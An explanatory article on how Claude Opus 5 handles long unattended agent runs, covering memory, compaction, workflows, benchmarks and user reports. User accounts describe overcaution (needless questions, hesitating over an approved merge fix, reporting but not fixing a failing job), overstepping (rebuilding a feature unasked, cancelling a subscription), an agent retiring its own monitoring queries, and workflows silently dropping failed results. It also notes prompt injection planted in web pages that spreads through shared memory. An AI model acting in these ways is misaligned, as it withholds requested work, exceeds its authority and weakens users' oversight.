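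A session can use up to eight memory stores, each holding up to 10,000 documents, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Once a store is full, the agent can't add documents, but it can still edit existing ones. The service keeps old versions for at least 30 days, so a developer can find out which session wrote a bad note and restore the earlier text.

Shared memory can also spread mistakes. If one session saves a wrong conclusion, or an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, every later session that reads the store is exposed to it. Developers can make a store read-only, which suits company standards and other material that the agent doesn't need to change.

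The notes an agent saves over many sessions start to repeat and contradict each other. Anthropic's Dreams tool tidies them. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, Claude reads a memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new observations added. This takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and it doesn't train the model or continue the agent's task. The original store is unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

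That review is worth doing because a dream keeps the latest value when entries conflict, and Tuesday's note may be the wrong one. The cost of a dream grows with the length of the transcripts. Reading 30 sessions of a million tokens each would cost $150 for a single pass at Opus 5's ordinary input price. Dreams have supported Opus 5 since 1 August and are still a research preview.

### The same night in Claude Code

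Claude Code can do the database job on the company's own computers. Instead of a rubric, the user can set a goal, which is a condition such as "all tests pass and no file imports the old library". A separate evaluator checks the condition when the agent finishes a turn, and if it isn't met, the agent keeps working. It helps if the goal requires the agent to show evidence, such as the test output, because an evaluator that sees only the agent's claim has little way to check it.

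Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, give firmer control. A hook triggered when the agent tries to stop can run the tests and send the agent back to work if any fail, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If a test can't pass, perhaps because it needs a server that is off at night, the hook would keep sending the agent back to an impossible task, so it should let the agent stop after a few attempts.

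Several changes in the week of Opus 5's launch affect unattended runs. According to Anthropic's digest for that week, long tool calls now send regular signs of progress, which makes it easier to tell a slow test suite from a frozen one. Code review now runs in a background subagent with its own context window. In auto mode, where a classifier decides on permissions, certain checks, including those for dangerous delete commands, now go to the classifier instead of opening a dialog. As a result, an overnight run is less likely to stall, but a model now makes some decisions that a person used to make.

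Closing a laptop can also stop a local run. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes a research preview in which Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers when triggered by a schedule, an API call or a GitHub event.

### When the context window fills

At the token counts used above, Opus 5's million-token window would fill after about 495 rounds, or shortly after 6 a.m. Compaction makes room by replacing older turns with a summary. Claude Code does this automatically as the window fills.

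Compaction also saves money, because the agent no longer rereads the old turns in every round. Without it, cached input for those 495 rounds costs about $130. If the harness compacts after every 200 rounds and cuts the context back to its starting length of 10,000 tokens, the cost falls to about $53, plus a little for the summaries.

Summarizing loses detail. If the user said at 10 p.m. not to touch the invoice tables and the summary leaves this out, the agent may change them at 4 a.m. Rules that must last all night belong in the system prompt or CLAUDE.md, and for a rule this important, a permission should also block the change.

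Since 14 September, developers using Anthropic's API have been able to choose when to compact. They can compact in the background and keep the most recent turns word for word after the summary. A good time to compact would be just after the agent finishes one part of the program, when it is least likely to need the details again.

### Dynamic workflows

With dynamic workflows, an agent writes a program that starts other agents, passes results between them and returns a combined answer. To change 400 files, the program might assign one agent to each file and a second to check the change. A single agent would be slow at this task. It could hand the files to subagents without such a program, but if each returned a 500-token report, the reports alone would add 200,000 tokens to the main conversation.

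Workflows have been available in Claude Code since May and in Managed Agents since October. For large jobs, they replace the older method, in which the main agent assigns each piece to a subagent and reads each report itself. Subagents are still better when the main agent needs to ask follow-up questions.

Workflows make it easy to overspend. In Managed Agents, they start without an approval step, and they are on by default in the October version of the multi-agent settings. Interrupting the main agent doesn't end the workflows it has started, although a session budget pauses them.

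In Claude Code, recovering from a failure can also mean repeating finished work. Anthropic says that when a user relaunches a workflow, agents that finished before the failure return their saved results, but the failed agent and every agent that started after it run again. If the third of 400 agents failed, the relaunch would run 398 of them, including those that had succeeded. An agent that stalls restarts automatically with no record of its first attempt, but the changes it made to files remain, so it may find its file half converted.

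A workflow can also finish without completing all its work. Anthropic's sample script drops the results of failed agents, so a report on 400 files might cover 397 without mentioning the other three. For Managed Agents, Anthropic advises telling the agent to list anything the workflow didn't cover.

### Message threads

Since 2 November, developers who build their own harness on the Messages API have been able to use message threads. The API stores the conversation, so the harness sends only what is new in each round instead of resending everything. Anthropic says this makes requests smaller and shortens the wait for the first token. Anthropic doesn't mention a lower price, and the model still has to take the full conversation into account.

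A thread expires five minutes after its last request. A slow test suite can run longer than that, so the harness still needs its own copy of the conversation.

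## What the benchmarks show about long tasks

Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on almost every benchmark Anthropic published, sometimes by a wide margin. That doesn't settle whether it is better at long tasks, because a very hard task can still take only half an hour. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they are easy to divide among many people. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. To test endurance, a benchmark needs steps that depend on earlier work, and enough of that work to strain the agent's memory.

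These are the main scores in the system card from Anthropic. Most are averages over five trials with Opus 5 at max effort.

| Test | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench | 43.3% | 21.1% | 33.8% | Harbor |
| Frontier-Bench | 44.4% | 18.7% | 33.7% | Anthropic |
| DeepSWE | 68.8% | 59.0% | 69.7% | Anthropic |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 70.6% | 55.7% | 66.1% | Anthropic |
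| AutomationBench | 26.0% | 17.0% | 17.4% | Zapier |
| Toolathlon Verified | 80.6% | 79.9% | 79.3% (Mythos 5) | Anthropic |
| BrowseComp | 90.8% | 84.3% | 87.4% | Anthropic |
| ProgramBench | 93% | 90% | 93% (Mythos 5) | Anthropic |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1861 | 1593 | 1747 | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase | 1720 | 1346 | 1574 | Artificial Analysis |

The last two rows are Elo ratings, which rank models by comparing their work in pairs.

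### Coding

In Frontier-Bench, the agent works at a command line on problems such as physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. The two rows come from separate runs, so Harbor's 43.3% for Opus 5, for example, shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 18.7% and 33.7% for the other models. In both runs, Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score.

Anthropic ran every model in mini-SWE-agent, a publicly available harness, and averaged the scores over five attempts at each of the 74 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5% in that set-up and 34.4% in Harbor's results, where it ran in OpenAI's own Codex harness. So a change of set-up can move a score by about three points, much less than the gap of more than 20 points between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. At low effort, Opus 5 used 64% fewer output tokens than at its best setting and still scored 25%, compared with 18.7% for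 Opus 4.8.

The lead over Fable 5 is less certain. In Anthropic's run, safety classifiers declined requests in 26% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in 4% of Opus 5's attempts. If the affected Fable 5 attempts scored no better than Opus 4.8's average, Fable 5 averaged about 39% on the rest, which would halve Opus 5's lead. The published score is a fair guide to what a customer gets from Fable 5 with fallback on, but it probably understates what the model can do on its own.

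CursorBench comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 at max effort came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on it, at half the cost per task. The announcement's text gives no score for Opus 4.8, so this result supports the claim about Fable 5 more than the claim of a step change.

DeepSWE looks more relevant because its 113 software engineering tasks are meant to be long. They were written from scratch so that models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. Opus 5 scored almost ten points higher than Opus 4.8, a solid improvement but well short of the doubling on Frontier-Bench. It finished slightly behind Fable 5 and four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 72.7%. Anthropic doesn't report how long the agents worked on either benchmark.

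### Computer and office work

OSWorld 2.0 tests an agent on a live Ubuntu desktop, which it operates with a mouse and keyboard for up to 500 actions per task. Opus 5 completed 70.6% of tasks on the first attempt and Opus 4.8 completed 55.7%, so Opus 5 failed about a third less often. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to grade the tasks that needed a model as grader.

AutomationBench simulates a company with 47 connected apps. The agent gets one instruction and has to find the right functions, make dozens of calls that depend on each other, follow the company's written policies and ignore planted distractions. It passes a task only if every checked detail is right at the end. Zapier, the automation company that made the benchmark, keeps the scored tasks private. Opus 5 passed about 50% more tasks than Opus 4.8, but still failed about three in four.

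On Toolathlon Verified, there was almost no gain. This benchmark has 108 tasks in areas such as office work, online shops and data analysis, with more than 600 tools available. Anthropic ran each task three times:

| | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| Tasks solved all three times | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Average turns | 23.5 | 20.4 |

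Opus 5 was slightly more consistent, but the differences amount to one or two tasks. The middle two rows show whether a model solves the same tasks every time, which the average does not show. This consistency matters a lot to a company that runs an agent every night.

Scores also depend heavily on how strictly a test grades the work. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, gives the agent a set of case documents and a short request like one a partner would give a junior lawyer. Opus 5 met 93.7% of the grading criteria but met all of them on only 23.6% of tasks. On Harvey's private tasks, it met 94.1% of the criteria and met all of them on 11.7% of tasks. The typical task has 56 criteria, so even a model that rarely misses one will usually leave something for a person to fix.

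Artificial Analysis ran both of the benchmarks that use Elo ratings. GDPval-AA has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, in which an agent with access to a command line and the web produces documents, slides or spreadsheets. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Opus 5's work to Opus 4.8's about 82% of the time and to Fable 5's about 66% of the time. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reports a much smaller spread on the Intelligence Index, a broader set of tests, with 61 points for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 56 for Opus 4.8.

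These results are the strongest outside support for Anthropic's claims, though the firm worked with Anthropic to evaluate the model before release. The firm used its own harness, Stirrup, for the two office benchmarks, so the gains don't depend on Anthropic's software.

### The multi-week benchmark

AA-Briefcase seems to be the best test of a long-running agent. Its 91 tasks come from four simulated multi-week projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent has to find what it needs in thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and company files, some of which contradict each other. Graders check its work against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with those of other models.

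But the agent does each task in a separate run of up to 500 turns, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). It doesn't carry over its earlier submissions, so it never has to build on a bad assumption it made in an earlier week of the project.

In its July results, Artificial Analysis gives the time and cost of each run:

| Model and effort | Elo | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Turns |
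|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, max | 1720 | $17.79 | 36.2 | 103 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 1693 | $14.26 | 34.3 | 91 |
| Opus 5, high | 1606 | $10.41 | 25.7 | 76 |
| Fable 5 | 1574 | $22.30 | About 28.5 | – |
| Opus 4.8, max | 1346 | – | 24.1 | 55 |

The time for Fable 5 is an estimate that Artificial Analysis (2026) made in June, while the model was off the market.

At max effort, Opus 5 took about 50% longer than Opus 4.8, mainly because it used nearly twice as many turns. The extra work alone doesn't explain the better score, because at high effort Opus 5 took only a minute and a half longer than Opus 4.8 and still scored 260 points higher. It was also faster than the estimate for Fable 5.

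When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in June, Fable 5 led the table but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Strong models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. This gap shows a real weakness in office agents when they have to combine a lot of material, but it doesn't measure how well they work over many hours.

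### What cost per task adds

Benchmark scores and token prices don't show how much a model costs per task. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same token prices, but on the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task at max effort, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis found that at high and xhigh effort, Opus 5 could score higher than Opus 4.8 for less money.

The highest setting is often poor value. On AA-Briefcase, moving from high to xhigh cost $3.85 more per task and added 87 points. Moving from xhigh to max cost another $3.53 per task and added only 27 points.

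On AutomationBench at medium effort, Opus 5 passed 24% of tasks at $0.89 per task attempted, or about $3.70 for each task it completed correctly. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 cost more than twice as much per attempted task. They passed about 17%, so each correct task cost more than $10.

These figures leave out the cost of finding the failures. If checking each result takes $5 of a person's time, the cost per correct task rises to about $25 for Opus 5 and at least $39 for the other two. Most of the cost is then the person's time, and a higher pass rate is worth more than cheaper tokens.

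Published costs also depend on assumptions, especially about caching. Anthropic calculated its multi-agent costs assuming perfect cache hits, which an agent with a slow test suite won't get. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5's cost per AA-Briefcase task at more than $31 in June and $22.30 in July, so small cost differences between models mean little.

### Work that outlasts the context window

ProgramBench comes closer to testing endurance. The agent gets a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It can't use the internet or tools that recover the original code. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. Anthropic left out 34 tasks because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests.

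Each model worked in five episodes of up to a million tokens. Each later episode started with an empty conversation and the code from the previous one, so the model had to understand and improve that code without any memory of writing it.

| Hidden tests passed | After one episode | After five episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both gained ten points over the five episodes, so Opus 5 kept the three-point lead it had after the first. This is good evidence that Opus 5 can keep making progress across several context windows, but weak evidence of a large improvement over Opus 4.8, which did so nearly as well. The score counts passed tests rather than finished programs, and one failing test can make a program unusable.

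BrowseComp tests memory differently. The agent searches the web for obscure facts with a budget of up to 10 million tokens, and the harness summarises its conversation whenever it reaches 200,000 tokens. An agent that used the whole budget would reach that limit about 50 times and would have to rely on summaries to remember which leads it had ruled out. Opus 5 scored 6.5 points higher than Opus 4.8, so it failed about 40% less often.

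Anthropic also gave BrowseComp to teams of Opus 5 agents. In one arrangement, five or ten equal agents worked on each question and sent each other messages, and one of them was responsible for the answer. In the other, a lead agent started as many subagents as it wanted and kept working while they ran.

The team of ten reached 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. It was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with the full budget, and the team of five was 5.6 times as fast. Doubling the team saved very little time but raised the cost. On ProgramBench, five agents reached a 60% score 2.2 times as fast as one agent. The lead agent with subagents was slower than the team at first but finished with the highest score.

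Anthropic calculated these times instead of timing the runs directly. It converted token counts to time at fixed speeds, added the measured time for tools and took the slowest agent's total. It also used a pre-release configuration without safety classifiers. The tests show what using several agents adds to Opus 5, but they can't show an improvement over Opus 4.8 because Anthropic published no matching results for that model. Splitting up a job also makes it less of a test of how long an agent can keep working, since each agent has less to do.

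### Research projects

Anthropic's index of overall ability, which combines many benchmarks, somewhat supports the term "step change". Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the long-term trend in model ability, and Opus 5 was the first Opus model above it. Its score of 162.1 was close to Mythos 5's 161.3, and their margins of error overlap heavily.

The results on individual AI research tasks were mixed. Anthropic compares these with the hours a skilled person would need. In one task, the model had to speed up a piece of low-level code, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold gain as equal to 40 hours of human work. Opus 5 managed 449-fold. In two others it missed the 40-hour mark:

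- Its compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, passed 80.9% of complex tests. The mark was 90%, and Mythos 5 reached 85.3%.
- Its forecasts had an error of 5.68, where the mark was below 5.3. Opus 4.7, two versions older, had done better with 4.78.

Anthropic ran these tests on an earlier snapshot that it considers representative of the final model. It concluded from daily use that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. AI was speeding up the company's engineering more than its research judgement. Anthropic's internal measures showed no jump when Opus 5 arrived.

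The announcement's warning about long autonomous research tasks is based partly on a small experiment in which models planned a protein-design project on their own. They had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to GDF-8, which regulates muscle growth, but not to the very similar protein GDF-11.

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early snapshot of Opus 5 twice, once at high effort and once at max. In one run, the model gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. Both times, it got stuck checking its work instead of producing designs. In other cases Anthropic describes, the model spent hours debugging a system for verifying results before it had any results.

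This is the clearest published evidence against relying on Opus 5 for a full day's unattended work, though three runs are far too few to give a failure rate, and the final model may be better than the snapshot tested. The experiment also exposed a problem that ordinary benchmarks would miss. Self-checking raises scores when a task is well defined and the answer is easy to test, but in an open-ended project the model also has to decide when it has checked enough.

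Opus 5 did much better on a biology task that, unlike the protein project, had a single numerical score and a clear finishing point. Anthropic gave each model up to 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens to predict which modified versions of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would assemble properly. Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 and matched or beat Mythos 5 under every condition.

### METR's estimates of task length

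METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task a model can complete. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. In August 2026, METR's time horizon page had no estimate for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. METR says it can't cover every release, so the missing estimates aren't a judgement on these models. METR also warned on the page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it didn't have enough long tasks.

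METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, much as Anthropic does with its research tasks. An agent might finish an "eight-hour" task in one hour, so a time horizon would not show how long Opus 5 can run.

METR did test Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers comparable to Opus 5 in AI research. METR (2026) gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. It still occasionally misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The same limit probably applies to Opus 5, since the protein project gave Anthropic reason to think it was weaker than Mythos 5 at open-ended work.

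In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and published its latest findings in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly at work that a computer can check but were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

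### Opus 5.5 and later models

Opus 5 soon lost its lead on AA-Briefcase. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Opus 5.5 scored 1796, 76 points more than Opus 5 had scored in July. The cheaper Sonnet 5.5 scored 1811, although the margins of error for the two newer models overlap. Elo ratings can shift as new models join the comparison, so Opus 5.5's exact gain over Opus 5 is uncertain, but it is much smaller than Opus 5's 374-point lead over Opus 4.8.

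METR also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. One of its five tasks was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work that a computer can check, largely because of strong results on the same task. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations, but METR approved the final text.

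A model with higher benchmark scores may still not produce work that an employer would accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI ability.

### Which tests measure endurance

| Test | Length of the work | What it mainly measures |
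|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench, CursorBench, DeepSWE | Not reported | Difficulty |
| GDPval-AA | One piece of professional work | Difficulty |
| AutomationBench | Dozens of dependent calls | Difficulty and accuracy |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Up to 500 actions | Difficulty, with some endurance |
| AA-Briefcase | 36 minutes on average at max effort | Difficulty with a lot of source material |
| BrowseComp | Up to 10 million tokens, with summaries | Endurance in searching |
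| ProgramBench | Five episodes of up to a million tokens | Endurance in coding |
| Protein-design project | 24 hours | Endurance and judgement |

Opus 5 eliminated about as large a share of Opus 4.8's failures on BrowseComp and ProgramBench, which test endurance, as on Frontier-Bench, where endurance matters least. The reduction was around 40% on BrowseComp and 30% on ProgramBench, compared with 28% in Harbor's run of Frontier-Bench. Opus 5 gained more than 20 points on Frontier-Bench but only 6.5 on BrowseComp and three on ProgramBench, where Opus 4.8 had already scored 84% and 90%, leaving little room to improve.

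"Step change" fairly describes the gain on many hard tasks, and Opus 5 also made fewer errors in long searches and coding projects with clear goals. The evidence for a step change is much weaker for open-ended work that lasts a day or more. Anthropic didn't run Opus 4.8 on the protein project. Both Opus models had 24 hours for the virus task, but Anthropic doesn't report how much of that time they used.

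## What early coding and enterprise users reported

Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5 includes 24 quotations, all favourable, from customers who tried the model before its release. They cover work that public benchmarks rarely test, such as companies' own codebases, contracts and financial models, and a few describe an agent working for hours or days. People Anthropic hadn't selected were much more divided. Many complained that the model needed too much attention, though some of them also praised its work.

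### What "reliable" can mean

Customers may call a model reliable for any of these reasons:

- It has a higher success rate, so it gets more tasks right on average.
- It varies less between runs, so the same task gives much the same result each time.
- It needs less supervision, so a person has to step in less often.

Suppose two agents each complete 80 of a company's 100 nightly jobs. If one agent always fails the same 20, the company can give those to a person. If the other fails a different 20 each night, somebody has to check all 100. An agent could also score well on both success and consistency by asking an engineer for help with every job, but it would be useless overnight.

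### Reports with figures

Only about a third of the quotations contain a figure of any kind. These are the main ones from speakers whom press coverage identifies:

| Speaker | Result with Opus 5 | Compared with | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Pham, Fundamental Research Lab | 9 points more accuracy in financial modelling, a third fewer turns and tool calls, 60% less time | Opus 4.8 | Success rate |
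| Fabian Hedin, Lovable | 22% better on its hardest agentic coding tasks, "far less variance" | Opus 4.7 | Success rate, variation |
| Ben Kus, Box | 8% better overall, 11% in data analysis, 17% in due diligence | Opus 4.8 | Success rate |
| Wade Foster, Zapier | 100% on one customer-retention workflow | Earlier models, which all failed it | Success rate |
| Niko Grupen, Harvey | Similar legal work with 26% fewer tokens | Opus 4.8 at max effort | Cost |

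VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, a cheaper AI model* names Pham, Foster and Grupen. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* (2026) names Kus, and MarketScale's 2026 article of the same title names Hedin.

Pham's report is the most informative because it compares Opus 5 directly with its predecessor, gives the gain in percentage points and averages over several effort levels. If the number of turns fell by a third and the total time by 60%, each turn took about 40% less time. In the earlier 200-round example, cutting a third of the rounds would reduce total input by about 55%, because the last rounds have the most input. Pham also says the model's "performance floor" is higher, which suggests fewer very bad results, but he gives no figure for this. He also doesn't give the number of tasks or the starting accuracy. The savings may not carry over to other work. On AA-Briefcase,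 Opus 5 at max effort took nearly twice as many turns as Opus 4.8.

Hedin's 22% gain at Lovable, whose customers build apps by describing them, is harder to interpret. He compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.7, which was two versions older, so part of the gain may have come with Opus 4.8. He is also the only one of the five who says the model varies less between runs. That could partly reflect its higher success rate. For a task that either passes or fails, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, so raising *p* from 70% to 90% cuts the variance from 0.21 to 0.09 without any separate improvement in consistency. On the public Toolathlon benchmark, Opus 5 was only slightly more consistent than Opus 4.8.

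Kus doesn't say whether Box's 8% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If Opus 4.8 had scored 70%, Opus 5 would have scored either 75.6% or 78%, with 19% or 27% fewer failures. An average also doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. Box's June post on a different model, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sets a new bar for enterprise content intelligence*, describes a task in which Opus 4.8 deducted a 20% Argentine tax that the source figures already included. The mistake spread through four calculations and badly distorted the projections. A company would care more about how often Opus 5 still makes such mistakes than about an 8% gain.

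Foster's 100% refers to a single workflow. Opus 5 read a workbook on the state of customers' accounts, flagged those at risk of leaving, alerted the right employee about each and wrote a summary for the retention team. Doing this without help is useful, but the model failed about three in four tasks on Zapier's full AutomationBench.

Grupen reports that Harvey ran Opus 5 at lower effort levels and got results similar to those of Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, with 26% fewer generated tokens. The two models have the same token prices, so the output bill is also 26% lower. He also reports better legal work overall, with the biggest gains in corporate governance and arbitration, but gives no figures for these gains.

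Anthropic also quotes two customers whom the three articles don't name. One scored Opus 5 nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 on first-round redlines, the edits a lawyer proposes to a draft contract. The other found it the strongest Opus model on a trading benchmark, with about a seventh of the reasoning tokens and less than half the delay.

### Impressions from the launch page

Customers who gave no figures say more about supervision. Cristian Rivera, a staff software engineer at Stripe, put the model in charge of his development environments for a weekend. According to Rivera, it built its own monitor, operated each machine and "pulled me in only for the judgment calls". Of the launch customers, he comes closest to describing a long-running agent. He doesn't say what work the machines were doing, how often the model interrupted him, or whether he later found mistakes, so another engineer couldn't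 tell how much attention a similar set-up would need.

Another customer used Opus 5 to monitor its services for faults. The agent flagged a possible anomaly, checked its assumption against the live system and found that nothing was wrong. It then saved the correction to its memory and retired the monitoring queries it had set up. VentureBeat, Hawley and MarketScale don't identify the company or the person who described this.

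Correcting a saved note is valuable, but retiring the queries is riskier. If the agent had wrongly decided that a real fault was harmless, it would have retired the queries most likely to reveal its mistake. The customer describes one success and doesn't say whether the agent ever dismissed a real problem.

Several customers describe more careful work:

- One says the model checks the branches, the template and the effect on tests before it hands over a code change, where older models jumped ahead and failed the company's checks.
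- A genomics team says it chooses statistical tests that rule out misleading explanations, confirms results by independent methods and stays on track through long analyses.
- An engineer redesigning a system says it objected to a proposal, kept objecting when the engineer insisted, and then suggested a compromise that kept the good part of the idea.
- A customer that makes slide decks saw the biggest gains in building a full deck and then revising it.

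These habits would reduce the need for supervision if they were consistent across many tasks. The code-change report is the most useful of the four because it mentions a check outside the model, although the customer doesn't say how often Opus 5 passes it.

### How companies choose their customers' results

Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* describes early access to an older model, Opus 4.6. Customers had a short time to try their hardest problems on it, and their reports of what worked and what didn't influenced the released version. The Opus 5 launch page includes no weaknesses reported by early customers, though they may have reported some.

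Some of the same customers comment on one launch after another. Hedin had already called Opus 4.6 "more autonomous" and better at design. A marketing executive at bolt.new, another app builder, said that Opus 4.6 diagnosed bugs on the first try that the company had failed to fix in five or more attempts with previous models. The praise for Opus 5's debugging and independence therefore closely resembles the praise for Opus 4.6, three versions earlier.

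Many of these companies sell products that run on Claude, so praising a new model also promotes their own products. The quotation about Kiro, a coding tool, ends by inviting developers to use Opus 5 there. The reports may still be accurate, because companies like these have large sets of real tasks to test on and lose business if they adopt a bad model. But outsiders can't rerun most of their tests.

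Publishing only favorable customer reports can make an ordinary model look good. If 50 customers tested a model no better than the last one, about half would see some improvement by chance, and their reports would be enough to fill a launch page. The independent benchmark gains make it unlikely that selection alone explains the favorable reports about Opus 5, but they don't confirm the size of any particular customer's gain.

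Reported results depend heavily on who selects them, as shown by the finance software company Model ML, which also tested Opus 5 before release. Its own post, *Claude Opus 5 now available in Model ML*, rated Opus 5 equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on number-heavy research and multi-step financial tasks. Model ML ranked Opus 5 and Fable 5 as the most expensive models to run, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol used up to 66% fewer tokens for comparable work.

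OpenAI's *Model ML completes finance work more efficiently with GPT‑5.6 Sol* (August 2026), its own account of the same company's tests, reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 16.6 percentage points higher than Opus 5 in "professional readiness" and used 36% fewer tokens per Excel workbook. Anthropic and OpenAI can both find customers whose results favour their own model. Model ML also has a commercial reason to conclude that no single model is best, because it sends each task to whichever model suits that task.

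### Favourable accounts from other users

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected dozens of people's reactions in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. Anthropic didn't choose them, but they volunteered their opinions, so the proportion of complaints doesn't measure how often the model fails.

Justin Angel reported the most concrete success. He gave Opus 5 about 1,000 reports of slow responses from a software system and asked it to make the system faster. The median response time fell from 2.6 seconds to 0.9, and the 90th-percentile time fell from 3.6 seconds to 1. Angel had to add a delay to the interface because it had become too fast. The model had a number to improve and could measure its progress, and it also does well on benchmarks under those conditions.

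Another developer, Anshu, reported watching the model refine 3D objects for hours. When someone doubted that the objects were original, Anshu pointed to the published scripts that had produced them. Theo, a developer who also used Fable 5, found Opus 5's code slightly less attractive but more likely to be correct. He said Opus 5 regularly caught things Fable 5 had missed.

A developer who makes a design tool reported on Hacker News that they had given Opus 5 and Fable 5 the same picture of a web page and the same instructions to reproduce it exactly. Opus 5 followed the picture more closely. For example, it kept the rectangular buttons with rounded corners, while Fable 5 drew pill shapes. Several readers still preferred Fable 5's page. In a second test, the developer estimated that Opus 5 had done 90% of the work on a finished site, although the page didn't adapt properly to different screen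 sizes. An AI tool had made the original designs, and one reader said a human designer's work would be a better test.

Many early opinions were based on very little use. deepakness, in *Claude Opus 5 first impressions*, decided after about 30 minutes that Fable 5 was no longer necessary. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Opus 5 had opened a browser and cancelled a user's ChatGPT subscription, but rightly called such stories isolated demonstrations. Max Leander first called the model a step change even from Fable 5 for game development and video trailers, but after more use he called it "very unreliable" and bad at producing anything specific.

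### Needless questions and unrequested work

At launch, Anthropic said Opus 5 needed less back-and-forth than its predecessors, Forlini reported. Some heavy users found the opposite.

Claire Vo, who hosts a podcast about using AI at work, asked Opus 5 to fix a one-line merge conflict (a clash between two versions of the same code). According to *My Surprising Verdict on Claude Opus 5* (Vo, 2026), the model raised the concern that the branch belonged to a colleague who might have unfinished work on it. The concern was fair in principle, but Vo had already asked for the change. The model would generally reach a sensible conclusion and then ask whether it or somebody else should act on it.

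Using subagents made Opus 5 more likely to hand back work it could do itself. Vo had several subagents check a change to some database code, and they returned a list of points for a human to verify, which Opus 5 passed to her. When she told it to investigate, it searched the web and completed the checks. In an unattended run, the checks would have waited until someone came back.

Paweł Huryn (2026), who writes about product management, describes similar trouble in *Claude Opus 5: The Best Opus Yet, Once You Heal It*. Opus 5 asked whether to follow a naming convention that was obvious from the folder it had just read. Five times in one session, it finished a task and then asked whether to update the documentation. One of Huryn's scheduled jobs had been failing for days, and the agent reported the fault but didn't repair it. Huryn responded two days later, and the repair took one command.

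But the model also acted without being asked. When Huryn asked how to improve a feature, it started rebuilding it. David Golden, one of the users Mowshowitz quotes, found it so eager to start work during discussions that he considered using Claude Code's plan mode for the first time in months. He also found it fixated on implausible security risks. Leander complained that it went down rabbit holes and did needless engineering.

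Both complaints are about judging when to act. The model asked about minor steps that the user could easily undo, and it went ahead with changes that the user was still considering. A general instruction to be bolder or more cautious would fix one problem and worsen the other.

### Unfinished work and mistaken reports

*Vibe Check* (Shipper and Parrott, 2026) describes the first week with Opus 5 at Every, a company that publishes articles about AI and makes software. It reports that the model argued with instructions, stopped before it had finished, and worked badly with the skills and plugins the company already used. The review came out on release day, so Every had tested the model before the public launch.

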